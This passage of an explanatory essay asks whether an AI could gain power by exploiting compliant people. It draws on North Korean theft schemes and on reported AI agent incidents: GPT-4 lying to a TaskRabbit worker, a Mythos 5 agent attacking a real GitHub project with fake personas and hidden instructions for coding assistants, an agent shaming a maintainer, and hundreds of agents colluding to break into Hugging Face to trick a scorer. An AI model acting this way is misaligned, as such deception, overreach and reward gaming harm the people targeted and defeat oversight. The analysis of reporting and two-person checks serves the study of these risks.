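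North Korea also runs schemes that take smaller sums from more victims. US officials say that one of them, FaceStealer, took over $400 million in 18 months by luring people into fake online meetings. According to Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack*, the other participants were AI-generated people or recordings of earlier victims. The call would go wrong, and the victim would install a "fix" that stole their cryptocurrency. The FBI seized more than 900 webcam videos of victims.

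### Workers with false names

North Korea also earns wages through programmers it sends abroad, mostly to China. They work remotely for foreign companies that think they have hired somebody else. UN sanctions bar other countries from letting North Koreans work on their territory, so hardly any company would knowingly employ them.

A worker applies under a stolen or invented identity, often an American's. When a company hires him, it posts a laptop to what it believes is his home. Someone in the United States receives it, connects it to the internet and lets the worker control it from abroad, so he appears to be logging in from an American address. This host may keep dozens of laptops in one house, a setup investigators call a laptop farm. The worker also needs someone to lend him a bank account or pass on his pay.

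The best-known host is Christina Chapman of Arizona. In 2020 a stranger on LinkedIn asked her to be the American face of a company. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme she joined placed workers at 309 American businesses, including a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. It used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators found over 90 laptops in her home in October 2023. She also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She pleaded guilty to fraud, identity theft and money laundering charges, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

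The income averages about $55,000 per company, far less than a successful theft but much more reliable. The companies trusted the documents, the interviews and the address, so Chapman didn't have to persuade any of them to trust her. She supplied the US address, which nobody abroad could do.

Other hosts did much less work and earned far less. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian whose schemes had affected more than 136 companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million. One of the Americans, an active-duty soldier during the scheme, received about $51,000. Two others received about $3,500 and $4,500. All three also lent their names to the workers, and two of them took drug tests for the workers.

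Estimates of the number of workers are rough. The monitoring team puts 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China and found smaller groups in seven other countries, including Russia and Laos. In 2024, the UN's panel published an estimate of about 3,000 workers abroad and another 1,000 inside North Korea, together earning $250 million to $600 million a year. Roughly $60,000 to $150,000 each would be plausible for programmers holding several jobs, though the state keeps most of it. Cryptonews' *CZ Warns of Advanced North Korean Hackers Posing as Job Candidates* describes an investigation that found five workers using more than 30 identities.

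Most of these workers seem to do the job and collect the pay, but some use their access to steal from their employers. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged four North Koreans with taking more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies that had hired them. In a separate case, someone in the fake-worker scheme copied restricted military technology from a Californian defence contractor. Chainalysis thinks that workers inside cryptocurrency firms increasingly help to prepare the largest thefts.

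AI has made the deception easier. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 interviewed a programmer four times by video and hired him. He had used AI to alter a stock photograph for his application. The company discovered the fraud when he began loading malicious software onto his new laptop. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude to prepare for interviews and to do the work once hired. Some apparently couldn't write code or professional English without it.

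This suggests that a chatbot was already supplying much of the skill that some of these workers were selling. A more capable AI might not need the worker at all, but it would still need someone like Chapman to receive the laptop.

### What the money is worth to North Korea

Kelly's *Why hacking became North Korea's favourite sport* gives North Korea's annual GDP as about $34 billion and its 2025 exports as about $470 million. On these figures, the Binance theft equalled nearly a fifth of GDP and 13 years of exports. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) puts the theft at 22% of GDP, and an analyst in CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea* puts it at a sixth of national income. The state publishes very little about its economy, so outsiders have to guess its size.

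These comparisons overstate the theft's value because North Korea can't spend frozen money. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* estimates that $3.6 billion remained after the freezes, or about a tenth of GDP, and brokers presumably take a share of that. But even in a normal year like 2025, the thefts came to about 6% of Kelly's GDP figure and more than four times his figure for exports.

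Official exports are a low standard of comparison for the stolen money, since the figures presumably leave out weapons sold to Russia. The Korea Times cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 by supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, more than TRM Labs' total for all North Korean thefts since 2017. That works out at nearly $5 billion a year, about as much as was left of the money stolen in 2026, a record year, after some of it was frozen. The Straits Times nevertheless describes the Russian income as now dwarfed by cryptocurrency.

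American officials say the stolen money pays for the regime and its weapons programmes, and The Straits Times reports that TraderTraitor alone could be funding nearly half the cost of North Korea's banned weapons. That share is hard to measure, because a government can spend stolen money on food and use its other income for missiles. The evidence about particular purchases is better. The monitoring team found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals involving military equipment and copper, which goes into ammunition. So North Korea can sometimes pay a supplier in cryptocurrency, without using a bank.

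### How much an AI would resemble North Korea

The resemblance is closest in the first few steps. The companies that hired North Korean workers saw only an application, some messages, some code and a face on a screen, all of which an AI could imitate. Hundreds of companies didn't notice that the person they had hired wasn't who they claimed to be. The Bybit and Binance thefts show that a handful of people, some of whom don't work for the victim, can be enough to start a theft worth billions. Experts told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members.

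But those members have a state's support. HotNews.ro's *Cum a devenit Coreea de Nord o superputere în criminalitatea cibernetică* reports that South Korea puts the North's cyber force at about 8,400 people, including technical support staff. The North Korean government has worked on these skills for decades, and it selects children who are good at mathematics for three to five years of specialised training. Of North Korea's advantages over an AI, this trained workforce would probably matter least, since a sufficiently capable AI would start with the skills and could run many copies of itself.

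An AI would find it much harder to replace the protection from arrest that North Korea gives its hackers. The FBI named North Korea within days of both thefts, which led to freezes and warnings but didn't stop the hackers. They presumably kept working, or soon resumed, with the same computers. They can leave evidence, lose half the money and try again next month. If somebody identified an AI behind a theft, it could lose its servers, and other providers could look for copies of it. It would have to hide far more carefully than North Korea does, which would rule out many of the more conspicuous thefts.

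An AI could store stolen cryptocurrency without a bank account, as North Korea does, and might hire some of the same brokers to exchange it, since they may not care who the customer is. But brokers, like money mules, can keep the money. North Korea has citizens abroad who can visit a broker, and it can offer years of business to brokers who don't cheat it. An AI that nobody could acknowledge would have less to offer and fewer ways to respond if a broker cheated it.

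North Korea also had an army, weapons factories and complete control of its territory before it stole any cryptocurrency, so it had somewhere to spend the money. It had tested nuclear weapons six times by September 2017, and TRM Labs' count of the thefts starts that year. The thefts have helped to pay for power that the state already had.

Income from cybertheft and fake IT workers has not made North Korea rich or independent. Its economy is still less than a fiftieth the size of South Korea's. It can't openly buy many of the parts its weapons need, it relies on Chinese banks and brokers to turn what it steals into usable money, and it has drawn closer to Russia. It depends on these partners partly because of sanctions, and the stolen money has not led other governments to lift them.

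However, the regime mainly wants to survive and keep its weapons, and the money has helped it do both. Adam Farrar, an analyst quoted by The Korea Times, thinks that the Binance theft, together with better relations with Russia and China, gives Kim Jong Un less reason to compromise over his nuclear programme. An AI might also want something that costs much less than running a country. One per cent of the Bybit theft would be $15 million. An AI that only had to keep itself running could get a lot of computing power for that, if it could find someone reliable to rent the servers.

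## AI agents that have tried to use people

AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Sometimes they reach a step that only a person can do or allow. In a few documented cases, agents have tried to hire, deceive or shame that person.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case is from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, when an outside research group tested whether the model could acquire resources on its own. It needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether he was working for a robot, GPT-4 replied that it wasn't a robot and had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

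GPT-4 was less independent than this suggests. The testers had suggested TaskRabbit, and one of them operated the website for the model, which couldn't browse the web itself. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The test showed that the model could invent a believable cover story when a person asked an awkward question, but not that it could find helpers without assistance.

The worker was an unwitting accomplice, but in a very small way. Solving a puzzle for a customer with poor eyesight is an ordinary paid task, and it only gave the model access to the next page. Three years later, an agent might not need his help. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHAs by itself, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

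### Fake identities in a British government test

The most serious case so far came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI. To measure how well models could hack, AISI gave each agent a simulated computer network and asked it to find a protected piece of data. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that some agents had gone beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations.

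AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an unsanctioned action.

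Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort to get a single person to approve a code change. After failing to find the data in the intended way, the agent, running on Mythos 5, searched the internet and came across myNetwork, a real program on the code-sharing site GitHub. A coincidence involving the developer's email address led it to believe that the program was connected to the test, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. It proposed a change that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained malicious code. The program's maintainer, the developer in charge of it, had to approve the change.

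Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to because he had been turned down for more than 20 internships. He noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that the agent insisted its code was harmless, then opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with itself.

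According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from this second account so that the comment would look like independent feedback. The fake colleagues in the Arup video meeting served the same purpose, as did the invented users that human attackers used to press the maintainer of another program, XZ Utils.

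The replies nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters they "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to help him check it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change.

Besides arguing in public, the agent emailed two developers under invented names, and some of the emails included malicious downloads. It replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accident. When GitHub suspended one of its accounts, it appealed. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant the developers might be using, so that the assistant might act even if the developers refused.

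This was a poor way to exploit a susceptible minority. A scammer would have dropped a target as soon as somebody exposed the fraud in front of the target. The agent kept going because it treated this particular project as necessary, and only the people in charge of the project could give it what it sought. Even when compliance is rare, asking many people makes it likely that someone will comply, but the agent had only a few people to ask.

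The agent had also chosen the wrong people, a mistake that any employee of the supposed target could have corrected. The project had nothing to do with the simulated network, so the maintainer's approval would not have given the agent the data it was looking for, though it could still have harmed people who used the program. An AI looking for someone in a useful position has to find out who holds that position.

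AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding. Demir had no responsibility for myNetwork and was there only to improve his CV.

### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous behaviour. Ordinary customers can't use the models in this form. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, AISI had also mistakenly given the agent the wrong instructions, which led it to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted limits.

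Willison considers it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He has a point about the hacking, since AISI had asked for it and removed the obstacles. The conditions don't explain as well why an agent invented a second person to support its lies. Some agents also broke the rules when they had the right instructions. No one had asked for the deception, which was also true of the models trained on users' approval.

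It isn't clear whether the agent understood it was dealing with real people. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If it believed this, its lies were closer to moves in a game than to a decision to harm somebody.

Anthropic investigated this in October by replaying the run from one point in the record. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays. When the researchers added observations about the risk of harming real people to its earlier reasoning, the share fell to 13%, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). So a belief that nobody would get hurt probably explains much of the behaviour.

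But once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of the replays, and in 5% when the researchers added evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) explains that the model concluded from its own progress notes that someone had already validated the approach. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in a separate analysis by AISI, Mythos 5 often admitted when asked that going ahead would cause harm, and then went ahead.

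The 83% applies to an agent that had already failed at its task and found what it took to be a promising target, not to how often Mythos 5 attacks people in general. In the original 43 runs, only one agent went as far as arguing with strangers under false names. With a single case, the true rate under the conditions of those runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 12%.

Newer models started the attack less often. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model did so in 0% to 13% of similar replays. Anthropic also says the protections in its commercial products would have flagged what Mythos 5 did, though outsiders can't easily check that claim.

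Anthropic says the model stayed on its assigned task and had no aims of its own. The incident is therefore evidence about the methods an agent may use when it gets stuck, but not about whether an agent would seek power.

### Shaming a maintainer and hiring strangers

In February 2026, an agent in use outside the laboratory tried a different kind of pressure. It had proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project kept such simple tasks for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated about his insecurities.

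Shambaugh didn't give in, and the agent later posted an apology. But a public attack can hurt someone even if every reader knows a machine wrote it, and an unpaid volunteer might approve a small change to avoid the trouble. The agent's owner was anonymous, so it's hard to know how much of this the agent did on its own initiative.

A simpler way for an agent to use people is to pay them rather than shame them. The same month, a website called RentAHuman began letting people offer themselves for hire to AI agents, for errands such as collecting a parcel or attending a meeting. Sign-ups soon far outnumbered jobs. A Wired reporter who signed up earned nothing, and some of the jobs he found were publicity for AI companies.

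A large number of sign-ups shows that many people don't mind the idea of an AI employer. They had volunteered to be contacted, so an agent with money could skip the search that takes up much of a scammer's time. But registering takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything. Completed jobs would be much better evidence, particularly jobs that an agent came up with on its own. If the owner tells an agent to hire someone to hold up a sign, the owner is the real employer and the agent is only passing on the request.

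Agents may not need a special website to recruit people. They could use the same job sites and messaging apps where human recruiters have found thousands of money mules and quite a few arsonists. GPT-4, for example, hired a worker who had signed up to do odd jobs for people.

### The attack that needed no accomplice

Also in July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

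In METR's account, the agents did this without a human accomplice and without having to persuade anyone. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face that people had left exposed on the internet, and the agents then exploited weaknesses in the company's software. People had also made this easier by setting impossible tasks.

The agents got help from each other instead. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and appointed some of them as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try risky experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test. Human recruiters similarly look for people with debts and little to lose.

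The agents complied far more often than people did, however. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They thought the research would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Many presumably also shared the same training, so an argument that convinced one was likely to convince others. An AI that can recruit other AIs this easily has much less need to recruit people, who might refuse.

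METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says it noted any removal important to its conclusions. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

So an AI does not always need to use people. In the British test, Mythos 5 turned to them only after ordinary hacking had failed, and AIs that are better at hacking may need them even less. But companies will presumably use AI to fix security flaws too, and if software becomes harder to break into, AIs will have more reason to deceive the people who run it.

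The Hugging Face agents did not need anyone to rent a server for them, because they ran code in a hacked cloud environment that a customer was already paying for. However, that customer could have noticed and shut it down.

The agents never had to solve that problem, because OpenAI was supplying the computers they mainly ran on. A large share of the agents stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and activity in the attack fell sharply. Seven hundred willing accomplices had helped the agents get into a well-known company, but by the following day the remaining agents still hadn't found what they went there for, a general way to trick the scorer.

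## How reporting and shared authority change the odds

A bigger audience gives an AI more chances to find a helper, but also more chances that somebody will report it.

### The race between a yes and a report

Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time. Each person has a probability c of complying and a probability r of alerting someone who can respond, and everybody else ignores it. If the first report ends the scheme, all that matters is whether the first person to react complies or reports. The chance of a success before the first report is

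c/(c + r)

If the compliance rate is 1% and the reporting rate is 10%, roughly what Lain and colleagues measured for fake phishing emails, the AI has a 1 in 11 chance that someone complies before anyone reports it.

This formula doesn't include the size of the population. If one report is enough to stop the AI, it asks only about ten people on average before someone reports it, so having millions more to ask doesn't help it.

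Often one report isn't enough. If nobody acts until m people have reported the AI, it fails only if all m reports come before the first yes, so its chance of success is

1 − [r/(c + r)]^m

With a threshold of ten reports, the 9% becomes 61%. The table keeps the reporting rate at 10% and changes the other two numbers.

| Compliance rate | One report stops it | Ten reports stop it | 100 reports stop it |
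| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If nobody ever puts the reports together, success only takes time, provided that somebody in the population would comply.

An AI can also get around a low reporting threshold by starting again under a new name. If each report stops only the name it was using, ten false names give it the same 61% chance as a threshold of ten reports. Needing several helpers lowers its chance, to only 9% if three people must comply before the tenth report.

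These formulas leave out time. If an AI emails 500 employees at once, one of them may type in a password before the security team reads the first report. That is enough for a theft that takes minutes, but someone who rents a server for the AI has to keep quiet for months. If each helper has a 5% chance per month of becoming suspicious and telling someone, one helper has a 54% chance of staying quiet for a year, while the chance that five helpers all do so is only 5%.

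People are also more likely to report a request if it is strange or obviously criminal. A good lie makes reports less likely because fewer people notice anything wrong.

### Where reports add up

Hardly anyone puts scam victims' reports together. Few victims complain, and those who do may go to different banks and police forces, sometimes in different countries. Each victim knows only one false name and one account number. This is probably part of why scammers can use the same stories for years.

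A company's staff can all report suspected attacks to the same security team, which can delete a phishing email from every inbox after one convincing report. But the team also gets reports about harmless emails and can't treat each one as an attack. Phone calls are harder to link to one another. The teenagers who attacked Transport for London needed several attempts to get a login reset, so the earlier refusals evidently didn't put enough people on their guard.

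For officials guarding a weapon, one report might well be enough to stop an AI's attempt to recruit them. The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons and expects them to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. If one official in 10,000 would comply and half would report the approach, an AI would have about a 0.02% chance of recruiting someone before the first report. These rates are guesses, and the real reporting rate could be much lower, because someone offered a bribe may fear coming under suspicion. There are also few such officials, so an AI couldn't make up for a low compliance rate by approaching more of them.

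### Needing two people instead of one

Shared authority makes the AI's task much harder if the people who share it decide independently. In a team of ten where each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying, the chance that at least one would comply is about 1 in 100. The chance that at least two would is about 1 in 22,000.

An AI that could try 1,000 such teams would almost certainly find one compliant person somewhere, but it would have only about a 4% chance of finding two in the same team. It would also have to approach up to 10,000 people. If even 1% of them reported it, that would mean about 100 reports.

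Suppose two particular people must both sign, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that both would comply is one in a million. But if the second person would believe half the lies that had fooled the first, the chance is one in 2,000, so the second signature halves the risk instead of making it 1,000 times smaller.

Requiring several people to approve a payment can fail if a thief deceives all of them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2017) describes a fraud against an American company that provides software for clinical trials. In September 2014, a clerk got an email that appeared to come from the company's president and included the president's photograph. It told her to help a lawyer with a secret acquisition. When the supposed lawyer phoned to ask for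 a transfer, she correctly told him that she needed an email from the president and approval from two senior colleagues. The thief then emailed all three of them in the president's name, both colleagues approved the transfer, and the company lost $4.77 million.

Two days later, the thief asked for another payment. One colleague approved again, but the other noticed a suspicious reply address, and the clerk wrote a new email to the president, who knew nothing about either transfer. All three people had relied on the same false sender for the first payment, so their agreement gave little more protection than one person's approval. The separate email to the president exposed the fraud, but the clerk might not have sent it if the thief had stopped after the first payment.

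In 2015, the toy company Mattel required two senior managers to approve transfers, but a thief got around the rule by posing as one of them. According to CBS News' *Mattel vs. Chinese cyberthieves*, a finance executive received a request that appeared to come from the new chief executive. She counted him as one approver and herself as the other, and sent over $3 million to China. Mattel recovered the money within a week, partly because the day after the transfer was a bank holiday in China.

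A second approver sometimes barely looks. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2024 a Citigroup employee credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280, and the colleague assigned to check the payment missed the error. Nobody was trying to deceive them, and the sum was nearly three times the annual output of the American economy. A third employee caught the mistake 90 minutes after the payment posted, by noticing a problem with the bank's balances. A check that uses different information, as this one did, is probably more useful than another signature on the same form.

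A rule also fails if one person can waive it. Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas, fell for a cryptocurrency investment scam and used up his own money. According to Bank Director, he then took $40,000 from his church and $60,000 from his daughter's college fund, and persuaded bank employees to help him get around the board's rules on transfers. Over about three months in 2023, he sent away $47.1 million of the bank's money, which made it insolvent. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) blames his dominance as well as control failures. Employees eventually reported the transfers to the authorities, but only after ten had gone through, according to Frank on Fraud's *It Was Internal Fraud. Bank CEO Sinks His Bank*.

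Heartland is an example of what one susceptible person in a useful position can do. The scammers got the $47.1 million from this small bank because everybody else there obeyed the person they had deceived.

### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

American rules for nuclear weapons are designed to ensure that the second person does more than sign off. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires the crew of a second centre.

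People can still fail to carry out the checks. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped inspections that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed the error for about 36 hours.

The two-person rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Launch officers check that the order is authentic, but they don't decide whether it is wise. So the rule protects well against one rogue officer but does little to stop a president who believes a false report of an attack.

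A second officer with the power to object may have prevented a nuclear attack in 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. The story comes largely from one crew member, and others have disputed his account.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

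XZ Utils is free software for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that it was used by nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless improvement, then kept sending more. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how, from April 2022, apparent strangers complained that Collin, the maintainer, was too slow. One of them, "Jigar Kumar", wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project.

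Many of these people used email addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, so the attacker probably invented these people. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly.

Collin was overburdened, but he had good reason to trust Tan, who had done useful work for months. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traced 2.6 years of Tan's activity and found only eight malicious changes to the code. As LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out, even paid maintainers with plenty of time welcome help from outsiders.

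In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. It would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux computers without logging in. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, which Tan had prepared, and not in the public code. XZ Utils had two maintainers by then, but they didn't share authority. Either could publish a release alone, so adding the second maintainer had doubled the number of people who could do serious damage.

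Tan and some more apparent strangers then pressed Linux distributors to adopt the new version. It had reached several test versions of Linux when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that failed logins were using too much processing power. He was measuring the performance of other software at the time. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a login took about half a second longer than before. He also remembered a strange error from a few weeks earlier. In *A backdoor in xz*, andresfreund (2024) wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

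Freund found the backdoor weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have included it in their main versions, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). The timing was certainly lucky, but it was less a matter of luck that someone would eventually find it, because the backdoor was slow and caused errors that other people had started to investigate. Each new computer running it gave someone else a chance to notice, and anyone who did could examine the software. The developers of another program, systemd, had also just removed the link that the backdoor relied on, for unrelated reasons, though older versions of systemd would have stayed vulnerable.

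A better-written backdoor might have lasted for years. According to LWN, the same attacker probably has other backdoors in place, so one discovery doesn't show how often such attacks fail.

Winning one maintainer's trust took Tan a lot of patient work. An AI could do useful volunteer work for hundreds of projects at once, and Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could make these attacks less laborious. But attempts on many projects also produce many warnings. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a group of apparent strangers who asked to take over a popular JavaScript project. The foundation that hosts it refused, spotted a similar pattern at two projects hosted elsewhere, and alerted their leaders and the US government.

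The alert recommends that a second developer review every change, even one from a maintainer. Such a review might have caught Tan, but many small projects have no second developer, and few people look closely at test data. Online, projects also tend to check for two accounts rather than two people. One AI could run both accounts, much as the agent in the British test invented a second engineer to agree with it. A project that relies on this rule therefore needs some way to confirm that the accounts belong to different people.

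### How quickly organisations tighten their checks

Debian withdrew the infected version the same day Freund gave his warning, and GitHub soon suspended Tan's account. The alert to other projects came 17 days after the public disclosure. Clean versions of XZ Utils took two months, according to Collin.

Identity checks seem to change much more slowly, though good measurements are hard to find. On 31 August 2023, the login company Okta publicly warned that callers were persuading help desks to reset the logins of powerful accounts. Attackers hit MGM less than two weeks later, apparently using the same method. Attackers also obtained similar resets at Transport for London in 2024 and at British retailers in 2025.

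The closest measurement of how long companies might take to introduce a stricter help desk is Verizon's finding that fixing half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months. An administrator can often correct these in a few minutes. A stricter help desk may well take longer because it also inconveniences genuine employees who have lost their phones.

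## How much power a few compliant people can give

Compliant people can give an AI money or access to somebody's systems. They can also give it the power to disrupt, meaning to stop other people from doing what they want, or lasting control, meaning that people or institutions keep doing what the AI wants.

A thief can spend stolen money long after the victim notices the theft, and discovering who burnt down a warehouse doesn't undo the damage. Access usually ends when somebody notices it, though an intruder keeps anything already copied. Control lasts only while other people go on obeying, so the AI would have to keep securing their obedience.

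The table sorts some of the cases already described by what they yielded.

| Case | Money | Access | Disruption | Lasting control over others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2020 | About $118,000, plus sales of accounts | 130 accounts, briefly | Twitter locked many accounts | None |
| Heartland bank, 2023 | $47.1 million | None | The bank failed | About three months' hold over its chief executive |
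| Arup, 2024 | $25 million | None | Little | None |
| Leyton fire, 2024 | None | None | About £1.3 million of damage | None |
| Transport for London, 2024 | None known | Three days | 148 systems unusable | None |
| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | None known | About 15 months as a maintainer | Little | A share in running one project, until discovery |
| Laptops hosted by Christina Chapman | More than $17 million | Jobs at 309 companies | Little known | None |
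| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion, much of it later frozen | At least nine days | Not clear | None |

Only the attackers at Heartland and XZ Utils came close to lasting control, and they lost it once someone found out. Most of the other attackers never tried to take control, so the cases don't prove that a few people can't hand over lasting power. But using them as evidence that a few people can do so means extrapolating from cases where attackers gained money and access.

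### The money compared with a company and a state

Walmart, the American retailer, sells about $700 billion of goods a year. The government of Portugal, a medium-sized European country, spends roughly $140 billion.

| Sum | Walmart sells this much in | Portugal's government spends this much in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $118,000 (Twitter) | 5 seconds | 27 seconds |
| $25 million (Arup) | 19 minutes | an hour and a half |
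| $1.5 billion (Bybit) | 19 hours | 4 days |
| $3.6 billion (Binance, after the freezes) | 2 days | 9 days |
| $7.4 billion (North Korea's thefts in 2026) | 4 days | 19 days |
| $88.3 billion (low estimate for Asia-Pacific scams in 2025) | 6 to 7 weeks | 7 to 8 months |

The comparison slightly understates the thieves' spending power. Walmart and Portugal have already committed most of their money to suppliers, wages and pensions, while thieves can spend what is left after laundering on anything someone will sell them. Walmart's profit is about $20 billion a year, so the Binance thieves kept roughly two months' worth of Walmart's profit.

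Walmart can lobby politicians and dismiss its staff, but it can't tax people, imprison them or send them to war. If a company with Walmart's sales can't buy control of a country, an AI with a few billion stolen dollars probably can't either, unless it can use the money in some way that Walmart can't.

### Why swindlers and spies don't end up in charge

Swindlers, spies and flatterers have exploited susceptible people for centuries. Some of these manipulators were extremely talented, yet hardly any ended up ruling a country, so sceptics can fairly ask why an AI would do better.

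One obstacle is that large gains attract attention. The police may ignore a theft of $1,000, but a theft of $1 billion brings in the FBI, foreign governments and companies that trace stolen money within days. Rival criminals want the money too, and a thief can't ask a court to protect it. As a swindler's business grows, he has to spend more on hiding, protection and bribes.

The more basic obstacle is that ruling takes a lot of people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to collect taxes, and engineers have to keep the power stations running. They can refuse, work slowly or leave. Deceiving someone until a payment goes through, as a swindler does, isn't enough to rule, because a ruler needs thousands of people to keep working day after day.

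There is at least one partial counterexample. In 1605, a man now known as False Dmitry became tsar of Russia after claiming to be a son of Ivan the Terrible who had supposedly died as a child. The lie gave people a reason to support him, but he also had troops from Poland, and he won largely because the reigning tsar died and the dead tsar's commanders changed sides. Moscow nobles killed him less than a year later.

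Spies have done more lasting good for their employers. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and historians often estimate that he and other spies saved it a year or two. His help was so valuable because the Soviet state, unlike a private swindler, had physicists and could mine uranium and build reactors.

Some successes are probably missing from the historical record, since an adviser who secretly steered a ruler for 20 years might never have been found out. But that adviser would still have depended on the ruler, who in turn depended on everyone else.

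The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. As the commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and think safety depends more on institutions, incentives and regulation. On their view, an AI could be very good at finding compliant people and still have only as much power as banks, employers and governments let it keep.

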